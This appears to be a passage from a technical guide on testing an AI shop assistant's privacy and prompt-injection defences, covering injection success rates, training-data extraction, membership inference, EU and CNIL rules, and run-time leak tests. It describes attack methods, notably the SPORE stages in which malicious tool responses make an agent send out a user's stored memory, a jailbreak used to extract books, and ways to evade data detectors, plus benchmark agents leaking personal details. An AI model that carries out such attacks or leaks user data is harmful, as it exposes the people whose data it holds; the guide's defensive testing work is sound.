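| Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% | After 15 attempts; 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, several types | 3.77% | Attempts in OpenAI's indirect tests | TechRepublic |

The browser figures don't form a trend. Opus 4.8 may look four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 partly because the attacker improved between the tests. The drop from 31.5% to zero is also hard to interpret, because the first figure excludes safeguards and the second seems to describe Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

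The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some scenarios probably resist almost every attack while others fail quickly, so a tester can't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate.

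Developers also differ in what they disclose. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one type of agent. Subtracting that score from one gives 3.7%, which is not comparable with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 because the attacker in that test adapted to the model's behaviour. Google and Meta published no figure in their cards.

OpenAI now uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play. In the August update, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for indirect attacks. TechRepublic points out that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product. The attacks in the two tests may also differ in strength. Still, the gap is a reason for Copperline to spend at least as much of its testing budget on invoices, reviews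 and incoming emails as on the chat box.

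## How is memorised personal data detected?

A language model can disclose personal data it memorised in training, even when that data appears nowhere in its input. Suppose Copperline fine-tunes an open model on 100,000 support chats to teach it the shop's tone. Rosa Lindqvist gave her phone number in one of those chats, and the tester wants to know whether a stranger could extract it from the fine-tuned model.

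Testers can plant invented secrets in the training text and measure how well the model learned them, try to extract real training text, or use a membership inference attack to try to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. These methods test only what the model itself retained, so leaks from retrieved documents or stored conversations need separate tests.

### Why training text comes back out

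Training raises the probability that a model gives to each token of its training text. For most text, the model can do this by learning general patterns such as grammar. No general pattern predicts a person's phone number, so the model can make the number more likely only by storing something about it. If someone later types the words that came before the number in the training text, the model may continue with the number.

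In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that even a very small model can memorise personal data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits. It was too small to store the whole dataset, and the team stopped training when it did best on new text, so overtraining doesn't explain the result.

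Larger models memorise more personal data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models and prompted each model with the text that came before them. The model with 6.9 billion parameters repeated 13.6% of the items exactly, and the one with 160 million repeated 2.7%. Memorisation also increased with the amount of training.

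Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of training text a model repeats grows with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies of the text in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Doubling any one of these therefore adds roughly the same amount each time. A tester who uses only short prompts will find less than the model has memorised.

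### Planted canaries

For a memorisation test, the tester plants canaries in the training text instead of in a prompt or a document. Carlini, Liu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Choose a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the gap at random and add the sentence to the training text. Add some canaries once and others many times.
3. Train a test model in exactly the same way as the real one.
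4. Calculate how likely the model finds the canary and every other way of filling the gap. The canary's rank is its place in that list, with 1 for the most likely.

The result is a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(size of the candidate space) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure | Meaning |
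| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.9 bits | The model finds the canary more likely than any other number |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | Someone who guesses in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | The same person needs a million guesses |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | The model is no help |

The maximum exposure depends on the format, so exposures from different formats aren't comparable. For eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, the maximum is 144 bits.

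A canary can rank first and still not appear in the model's output. In one experiment, the canary was a number about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, but it began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so always taking the most likely digit would have missed it. Exposure can therefore detect memorisation before ordinary prompting does. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure on fine-tuned models, where it detects slight memorisation that doesn't show in generated text.

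Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so a tester can score a random sample instead. Exposure is then roughly −log₂ of the share of sampled candidates to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the canary. A sample of a million can't measure exposure above about 20 bits, because usually no sampled candidate is as likely as a canary that ranks so high. For these cases, Carlini, Liu and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate.

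Models memorise a canary more strongly when it is repeated in the training data. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a canary planted once became about 1,000 times as likely as chance (roughly 10 bits), and one planted four times reached the maximum. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on a billion sequences, a canary planted once left no measurable trace, and one planted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits. In both models, the canary that reached about 10 bits made up one in 100,000 training examples. The models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a secret's share of the training data matters more than the number of copies.

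Training settings also affect how much a model memorises. Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different settings. They could extract a canary from one after nine insertions, while the other memorised much less. Copperline can use canaries to choose between settings before it trains the real model. It should run the test on a model of the same size, since a smaller one would probably memorise less.

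Copperline's tester might invent 60 customers with random nine-digit account numbers as canaries, and plant 20 of them once, 20 four times and 20 sixteen times. The tester should also count how often real customers' details recur. If Rosa's phone number is in the signature of sixteen emails that staff pasted into chats, the results for canaries planted once don't apply to her.

The method works only for someone who controls the training and can see the model's probabilities. Copperline rents its model, so it can't use the method to find out what data the developer trained the model on.

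### Extraction

Extraction tests check whether a model reproduces real text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and counts an extraction if the model produces the other 50 exactly. A tester who doesn't know which passages to try can instead generate a large amount of text with the model, keep the samples to which it assigns unusually high probability, and search for them in the training data.

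In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, using only its outputs. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style and output some text copied from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the model emitted training data 150 times as often as in normal use. Training the model to act as a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

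Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then compared the output with the original. For one well-known novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the team used a jailbreak. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The models are also now old.

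These results are poor evidence of how often commercial models leak personal data, because they concern books. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while Rosa's phone number may appear only once. The results do show that a refusal is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised something.

A filter that blocks exact copies has a similar weakness. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which a filter stopped every verbatim copy, but small changes to the prompt's style still extracted the memorised information. Copperline's tester should therefore search the output for Rosa's number with and without spaces, with a country code, and written out in words.

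### What the attacker already knows

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, distinguish three attacks by what the attacker knows beforehand:

| Attack | What the attacker has | Example at Copperline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Access to the model | Generate thousands of chats and collect the phone numbers in them |
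| Reconstruction | Access, and the text around a missing detail | Take a copy of Rosa's chat with the number blacked out and have the model fill it in |
| Inference | All of that, and a list of candidates that includes the right answer | Check which of four towns the model finds most likely as Rosa's home |

The tests need different baselines, because a model trained on no data about Rosa would still pick the right town a quarter of the time by chance. They also reveal different harms. Extraction may produce a real phone number without identifying its owner, while reconstruction and inference connect a detail to a person or an event. However, a name alone can do harm. If the training data consists of notes on cancer patients, anyone the model names from that data probably had cancer.

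Lukas and colleagues ran the attacks on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. Their attacker could see the model's probability for every possible next token, which is more than Copperline's chat page displays. They also tested two common protections.

Scrubbing uses software to find and remove names, addresses and similar details in the training text. On clinical records, such software found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. If Copperline's chats contained 100,000 names, a scrubber that found 97% would leave 3,000.

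Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds noise during training, so the model would turn out nearly the same without that record. In these experiments it greatly reduced leakage, but about 3% of the personal details still leaked. One reason is that the guarantee covers a single record, whereas a person's details can appear in many. If sixteen chats contain Rosa's number, leaving out any one changes little, so the guarantee protects the people who supplied the chats better than it protects Rosa.

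### Guessed and public data

If the fine-tuned model outputs Rosa's correct email address during a test, it may have memorised the address from her chat. It may also have learned it from a public web page during its original training, or guessed it, because many addresses consist of a first name, a surname and a common mail provider. If the tester left the order-lookup tool on, the address may have come from there, so extraction tests should run with tools and retrieval switched off.

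*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) checks the output against a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, to exclude invented details that only look real. A match still doesn't show whether the model memorised an address or guessed it correctly.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of the reported leakage is guessing. They measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

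overlap = (length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer) / (length of the answer)

Luo and colleagues tested whether three multilingual models, covering 32 languages, would reproduce personal details when prompted with the 100 tokens that came before each detail in the training data. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. They also measured overlap, the share of each detail that already appeared in the prompt. If a chat gives Rosa's fax number as 55501234 and her phone number is 55501235, the overlap is 7/8, or 0.88. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero.

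Luo and colleagues conclude that genuine memorisation of personal data is rare. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the overlap limit excludes addresses that a model could have guessed but may also have memorised. However, when they prompted with a name, the models could produce matching addresses whether or not the address had been in the training data, which points to guessing. Their rates are also much lower than the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and data, so the cause of the gap isn't clear, but Subramani and colleagues counted every exact match, including any that could be guessed from the prompt.

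A more direct control is to run the same test on people whose data the model never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. It completed unseen passages at about 24% of that rate, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were predictable text. Many email addresses are about ten tokens long, so tests for personal data have the same problem. Random digits are harder to predict than Wikipedia text, but the tester can't assume that the digits around a known fax number are random.

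Copperline can turn the comparison into a test with a known false-alarm rate:

1. Before training, set aside 999 customers at random and remove every trace of them from the training data.
2. After training, give the model the text that comes before each of these customers' phone numbers, and record the probability it assigns to the correct number.
3. Do the same for Rosa, whose chat was in the training data.
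4. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of held-out customers who score at least as high as Rosa) / (999 + 1).

If four held-out customers match or beat Rosa's score, *p* is 0.005. If the tester flags every customer with a *p* of 0.01 or less, a customer whose data the model never saw has at most a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Because that rate applies to each customer separately, a test of 10,000 customers could produce about 100 false alarms even if the model had memorised nothing.

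The held-out customers have to resemble the others. If they are all recent customers with a new style of phone number, the test result may reflect the difference in style rather than memorisation.

A control model helps with public data. The simplest is the open model before fine-tuning. If it already produces Rosa's number, Copperline's chats weren't the source. But this model also hasn't learned the layout of Copperline's chats, so it may guess worse for that reason alone. A better control is a model fine-tuned on the same chats without hers. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formal version, counterfactual memorisation, which is the average difference in performance on a record between models trained with it and models trained without it. Training a model for each customer would be too expensive. Copperline could instead randomly split its customers in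 half and train one model on each half, so that each model serves as the control for the other half.

None of these tests can show that the model has memorised nothing. If Rosa's number doesn't stand out, a longer prompt or a better attack might still extract it. A run with no leaks could also mean that the leak rate is too low to detect with the number of prompts used.

A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a 50-token passage from a book could be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it, but nobody could generate enough text to see such a passage appear. They therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

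### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training set. The answer can itself be sensitive if the training set is a hospital's records, because a match shows that someone was a patient. A match in Copperline's chats is less sensitive, since it shows that Rosa bought a kettle.

The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts a record and treats an unusually good prediction as a sign that the record was in the training data. Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

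Membership inference attacks are weak on large pretrained models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They give two reasons. The models go through a huge dataset only a few times, so each record has little effect on them. Texts inside and outside the training set are also hard to tell apart, because they may share long passages.

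In a stronger attack, the tester trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports this attack on models of up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few auditors could afford to repeat it on a commercial model.

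Some better results come from a poor choice of non-members. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) includes a "blind" baseline, which classifies the texts without using the model. On one set of code from GitHub, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.79, while the best attack reached 0.85. Most of the attack's success could have come from differences between the member and non-member code, such as its age. On scientific papers, where the baseline scored 0.50, the best attack reached only 0.57.

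Another response is to combine weak signals. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes recent attacks that test whether a whole dataset was in the training data. Such attacks might help a publisher find out whether a developer used its archive, but they can't show whether the training data included the archive's one letter from Rosa.

Fine-tuned models are easier targets, probably because the dataset is smaller, training often repeats it several times, and the original model is available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses this comparison. At each place in a record where the fine-tuned model's first choice of token is wrong, the attack measures how much more or less likely the correct token is than in the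 original model. If the increases outweigh the decreases, the record was probably in the fine-tuning data. The attack runs each model once on the record and needs no further training. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the privacy risk of fine-tuned models is substantially greater than researchers had thought.

A negative result on Copperline's rented model is therefore almost no evidence about whether Rosa's data was in the developer's training set. The attack is worth running on the model that Copperline fine-tuned, and it takes few resources. The tester should use the randomly held-out customers as non-members and report how many members the attack finds at a low false-alarm rate. An AUC is an average, so it can look harmless even when the attack identifies a few customers with near certainty.

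### What regulators ask for

A developer may want to claim that its model is anonymous, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set out the conditions in Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB (2024) rejects the idea that a model contains no personal data just because its weights are numbers. A model built to provide details about people in its training data can't be anonymous. For any other model trained on personal data, authorities decide case by case, and two probabilities must both be insignificant:

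- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not

The developer has to consider all the means that it or anyone else, including people who aren't supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

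The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but it applies the condition to every person in the data. A low average leak rate can therefore be misleading. At a rate of 0.06%, for example, 60 out of 100,000 customers would have their data leaked. People whose details recur in the data are likely to be most at risk, so an audit should test them separately.

The EDPB lists membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction among the attacks to test. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. The developer should document its risk assessments, the measures it took for each source of data, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a data protection authority can't confirm from this that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

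France's data-protection authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The procedure starts by checking for warning signs, including names and addresses in the training data, rare or duplicated records, a model that is large relative to its data, and fine-tuning on personal data. Copperline's model has most of these. A model with no warning signs may still have memorised personal data, and CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need attack tests.

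CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical reports after replacing the patients' identities with codes. Simple queries extract personal data, but only from the public text used in the original training. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. Stopping reduces testing but may require stricter safeguards.

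A company that builds an application on a model that isn't anonymous may still be able to show that using the application falls outside the GDPR. Users must be unable to reach or copy the model, and measures such as access limits and output filters must make it sufficiently unlikely that anyone could extract personal data. CNIL requires attack tests on the application in every such case.

CNIL is also helping to build a tool for these tests with France's cybersecurity agency and two other public partners, a project announced in *PANAME* (2025). In March 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try the software library, which tests models for data extraction and re-identification. A separate tool, Genmod, traces which open models derive from which others, and CNIL released a new version in August, according to *AI: the CNIL updates its traceability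 tool for open-weights AI models* (2026). A fine-tuned model can retain what the models it derives from memorised, so Copperline could use Genmod to identify which earlier models to investigate.

CNIL advises developers to repeat the analysis as attacks improve and to give users a way to report leaks. If someone extracts personal data, the developer must consider whether this is a data breach. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the developer must report it to CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, the developer must also tell the people affected. CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer that tested its model properly, documented the results and responded well may escape liability if an unforeseeable advance made the attack possible.

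## How is the handling of personal data at run time tested?

Run-time tests trace personal data through the application and check who receives it. Copperline could disclose Rosa Lindqvist's address even if the model it rents has memorised nothing about her, because its systems give the model her address whenever she asks about an order. Personal data also reaches the assistant when customers type it, when the retrieval system finds it in a document, and when the application saves a summary of a chat for later.

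### One record and its exits

The tester creates Rosa's account on a test copy of the shop and puts a different canary in each place that holds her data. The delivery note on her order contains HERON-2093, the saved summary of an earlier chat contains PLOVER-5518, and the message she types during the test contains DUNLIN-7740. If one of these strings appears where it shouldn't, the tester knows whose data leaked and where the application got it.

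Rosa then asks why her replacement kettle is late.

| Step | Data involved | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The website receives Rosa's message | What she typed | Copperline's logs |
| Copperline's code adds the chat summary and sends the prompt | Message and summary | The outside company that runs the model |
| The model looks up the order, and the code sends it the result | The whole order record, with phone number and address | The same company |
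| The assistant emails the courier | Whatever the model writes in the email | The courier |
| The assistant replies | A new delivery date | Rosa's screen |
| The code saves a summary of the chat | Whatever the summary contains | Any later session that loads it, possibly another customer's |

Rosa sees only the reply, which contains nothing but a date. By then her full order record has gone to the model's provider, and perhaps to the courier.

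*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how many leaks a check of the final reply misses. It tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others, using tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. The final output leaked sensitive data in 27.2% of runs, but counting messages between agents and shared memory as well raised the figure to 68.9%. The paper defines a leak strictly. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields and needed three of them, and any other field in an internal message counted as a leak even if it never left the company. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. The gap still shows why Copperline needs to record every channel through which an agent can pass on data.

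### Who may receive what

The tester has to decide what is allowed before calling anything a leak. A small matrix sets this out for Rosa and a second invented customer, Tomas Okafor.

| Who asks or receives | Whose data | Route | What is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa, signed in | Rosa's | Order lookup | Her order, address and delivery date |
| Tomas, signed in | Rosa's | Order lookup with her order number | Nothing, including whether the order exists |
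| Tomas, signed in | Rosa's | A question that resembles her saved chat | Nothing |
| Tomas, signed in | Both | A question about a gift she sent him | The delivery date, but not the price or her address |
| A visitor who hasn't signed in | Rosa's | A product review she posted | The published text |
| The courier | Rosa's | Email from the assistant | Name, delivery address and order number |
| Support staff | Rosa's | Log search | Order number, but no phone or card number |
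| The model's provider | Rosa's | Prompt | Only the fields that the question needs |

The first row is there to catch an assistant that refuses every request, which would pass all the other rows. The gift order is harder to judge because it concerns two people. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests language models on information that concerns more than one person, where one person's request can expose someone else.

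To check whether one user can see another's data, the tester signs in as Tomas and asks for Rosa's details by name and by order number. The tester then asks about a late kettle in words close to Rosa's, to see whether the application retrieves her saved chat. The tester should also run both sessions at the same time. If the code keeps the current customer in a variable that all sessions share, or reuses a stored answer without checking who asked, the fault may appear only when both users are active at once.

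These tests need to check Tomas's prompt as well as the reply he receives. If PLOVER-5518 is in the prompt, the separation between customers has already failed, even if the model declines to discuss Rosa. A differently worded request might still lead the model to reveal the summary.

Tests of retrieval permissions are more exact without the model. The tester queries the retrieval system directly as each user and checks that every returned passage comes from a document that user can open. A property-based testing library can generate thousands of combinations of users and queries. The test documents should include some that the user recently lost access to, because a search index may still hold the old permissions. They should also include long documents, because code that splits a document into passages may fail to copy the access label to each one.

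A log can help find breaches that the tests missed. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the identifier and hash (a short fingerprint) of each retrieved passage, and the identity and filters under which the search ran. An investigator can then check whether a search crossed a permission boundary. OWASP advises against logging the passages themselves, because they could then leak from the log too. Hashing protects short values poorly, though. Anyone who obtains the hash of Rosa's phone number can hash every possible number until one matches.

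**Tool calls, logs and the provider.** The tester records the traffic between the application and each outside service and compares the outgoing data with the matrix. The tester also needs to search the logs after failed runs as well as successful ones, because error-handling code often saves the whole input to help developers find the fault. For example, the tester can make the order lookup time out, then search the logs, error reports and analytics for all three canaries.

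Some applications replace personal details with placeholders before sending a prompt to the provider, then put the real values back into the reply. Tests should check that the recorded prompt contains no real values and that the code restores a user's phone number only in that user's reply.

### Taking data from an agent's memory

Many agents keep long-term memory, a database of facts from earlier sessions that the agent searches when a new message arrives. Providers usually tie each user's memory to an identifier so that no other user's query can reach it. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) assumes, without testing it, that this isolation works, and presents an attack that comes from a tool instead. The agent retrieves the victim's own records in the victim's own session, which isolation permits, and then includes them in a command to a tool that the attacker runs.

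The attack, which they call SPORE, has three stages:

1. When the agent first calls the malicious tool, the tool's response contains an instruction to call it again and include the conversation so far. The instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory.
2. Each later response contains only a topic. The agent searches its long-term memory for that topic, as it does with any new input, and sends what it finds back to the tool. The attacker picks topics far from those already covered, to avoid getting the same records twice.
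3. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool plants a further instruction that restarts the process during a later, unrelated question.

Separating the instruction from the topic matters because the agent searches by similarity of meaning. When every response repeats a long instruction, the searches resemble one another and return many of the same records.

Gao and colleagues filled a memory with 200 records from a collection of medical conversations and used GPT-5-mini as the agent's model. The table gives the share of records that the attacker obtained.

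| How often the user's requests called the tool | Records extracted |
| --- | --- |
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| 20 times, each followed by ordinary questions in the same session | 47.0% |
| Once, followed by ordinary questions in the same session | 14.0% |
| Once, with the restart instruction saved in long-term memory, followed by 200 routine questions | 76.5% |

With 200 calls, the best earlier method adapted to this setting extracted 30.0%. The last result depends on the user repeatedly asking about a topic close to the planted instruction, such as last week's plans. With less similar questions, the rate was 42.0%. During the attack in the 200-call test, the agent answered only 61.5% of the user's questions properly, so a real user might have noticed that something was wrong.

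On two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, extraction ranged from 29.5% to 67.5% across three settings. Where extraction had been 80.0%, a system prompt that prohibited sending private data reduced it to 32.5%, and a model that screened tool responses for injections reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to limit which classes of record each tool can receive, but they don't measure how well this works.

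Copperline can run a harmless version of the attack. The tester fills Rosa's memory with 200 invented facts, each with its own marker, connects a test tool that records its inputs, and counts the markers that reach it. It helps to do this first with a non-malicious tool, because the assistant may leak personal data even without an attacker. For example, it may send Rosa's health details to the courier's system when she asks about a kettle.

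### Detectors and how to fuzz them

Canaries work only in data that the tester planted. To find real customers' details in prompts, replies and logs, Copperline needs a detector, and there are three common kinds:

- **Patterns** match the shape of a value, such as an email address. For card numbers they can also verify the last digit, which a formula derives from the others, and so reject about nine in ten random strings of the right length.
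- **Named-entity models** are small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in running text.
- **Language models** can recognise a description that contains no name or number. They are slower and more expensive, and if an outside company runs the model, the detector itself becomes an exit.

A fuzzer for personal-data detectors starts with a message whose personal details the tester has labelled. One such detail might be Rosa's invented phone number, 07700 900123. The fuzzer changes how a detail is written and updates its label, so the tester always knows the right answer.

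| Change | Example | Detector that may miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | +44 (0)7700-900-123 | A pattern that expects eleven digits in a row |
| Words | Oh seven seven double-oh, nine double-oh, one two three | Any pattern for digits |
| Language | The same number in Arabic or Hindi numerals | A pattern that accepts only 0 to 9 |
| Misspelling | roza lindquist | A list of customers' names, or a named-entity model that relies on capital letters |
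| Split value | 07700 in one message and 900123 in the next | Any detector that reads one message at a time |
| Description | The woman above the bakery on Mill Lane | Patterns and most named-entity models |

Values are also split in ordinary use. Many chat pages display a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and a filter that checks each piece separately can miss a number split across two pieces. The test set also needs harmless lookalikes, such as an eleven-digit part number or a toaster brand named after its founder.

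Testers score a detector by two measures:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all personal details present

Suppose 1,000 test messages contain 200 personal details.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 150 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 147 | 190 |
| Precision | 98% | 76% |
| Recall | 73.5% | 95% |
| Details missed | 53 | 10 |

Detector A is nearly always right when it flags something, but it misses more than five times as many personal details as B. If Copperline removes whatever the detector flags, the share of personal details that leak is 1 − recall, or 26.5% for A and 5% for B. Precision doesn't affect that share, but a detector with low precision also removes information the assistant needs to help a customer, such as the brand of their toaster.

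The risk is higher for a whole message than for a single detail. If a message contains three details and B has an independent 5% chance of missing each, at least one gets through 14% of the time. Testers should also report recall for each kind of change, since a detector with 95% recall overall could still miss every number written in words.

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared methods for detecting leaks in agents' records. This is a slightly different task, because the method has to recognise a particular secret rather than any personal detail. Searching for canaries had perfect precision but a recall of 8%. Adding patterns raised recall to 18%, and adding a language model raised it to 93.4% with a precision of 95.2%. Most of the leaks were paraphrases, which contain no marker to search for. A canary search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the application didn't copy the text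 word for word.

The precision in that test wouldn't carry over to ordinary traffic. The published error rates imply that about half of the test passages contained a leak. If one passage in 100 did, the same method would find 93.4% of the leaks, but only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

### Synthetic test data

Run-time tests try to make the system leak personal data into logs, outside services and other people's sessions. If the tests used real customers' records, a successful one would be a breach, and the bug report would probably contain a copy of the data. Invented records avoid this. The tester also knows what they contain, and so can count exactly what leaked.

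An invented value can match a real person's data. El Yagoubi and colleagues generated phone numbers with real area codes, and some numbers of that kind will be in use. Values reserved for fiction or testing are safer. Britain's telephone regulator reserves numbers such as Rosa's for film and television, and payment companies publish test card numbers that pass the checksum but can't be charged.

AgentLeak uses three kinds of invented values. Canaries, which are easy to find, show whether the recording works. Fake identifiers in a valid format test pattern matching. Plain statements, such as a sentence about a diagnosis, test whether a detector can recognise personal data by its meaning.

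Unrealistic data can make an application look safer or riskier than it is. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed words such as "confidential" from its invented scenarios, because people rarely label secrets in everyday messages and the label would give the model a hint. Records also have to agree with one another. If the order system and Rosa's email give different delivery dates, the assistant may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to privacy.

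Copperline can compare its synthetic messages with summary statistics from real ones, such as message length, the share with typos and the number of details per message. A stronger check is to measure the detector's recall on a small sample of real messages that authorised staff have labelled inside the live system. If recall is 95% on the synthetic set and 80% on the real sample, the synthetic messages are too easy.

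### The same fact, a different recipient

Rosa tells the assistant that a tremor in her hands makes heavy kettles dangerous. The assistant should use this to recommend a lighter kettle, but it has no reason to tell the courier. No detector can settle such cases from the text alone, because the right handling depends on who would receive the information. Her doctor may need to know about the tremor, while her employer may have no right to know.

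To analyse how AI systems handle personal data at run time, researchers usually use contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five elements that the theory uses to describe each flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes. Changing one element can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

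PrivacyLens turned 493 flows of personal data into tests. Shao and colleagues drew the flows from American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and paid volunteers, then expanded each into a short story and a record of an agent's tool calls. In one test, an agent helps John email his manager after reading a calendar that shows he is talking to other employers. The model under test first says whether sharing that information would be acceptable, then writes the email.

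Models were much better at answering questions about privacy norms than at following those norms. When prompted to protect privacy, GPT-4 answered 99% of the questions correctly but leaked in 25.7% of the cases where its action was helpful. Llama-3-70B also answered 99% correctly and leaked in 38.7%. A questionnaire about privacy is therefore a poor substitute for running the agent. One limitation of the design is that a GPT-4 agent made all the earlier tool calls and the other models wrote only the last step.

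*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks in working copies of a forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat or email thread, only part of which the agent needed. In one, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. Depending on the model, agents leaked irrelevant personal details in 10% to 46% of tasks. A prompt that listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples cut this to 6% to 18%, though the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. The plainer privacy prompt in PrivacyLens had hardly helped, which suggests that the examples matter.

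The risk of a leak depended heavily on how much the agent had to write. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wishlist. Emails and chat summaries at Copperline therefore deserve more tests than order lookups.

Those models are all out of date, but *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve current agents on 936 tasks across eleven applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. Each task has a contract that lists the protected facts and who mustn't receive them. The team kept a fact on the list only if a language model judged its disclosure wrong from three points of view, including that of somebody who rarely worries about privacy. They also checked that the agent could finish the task without disclosing it.

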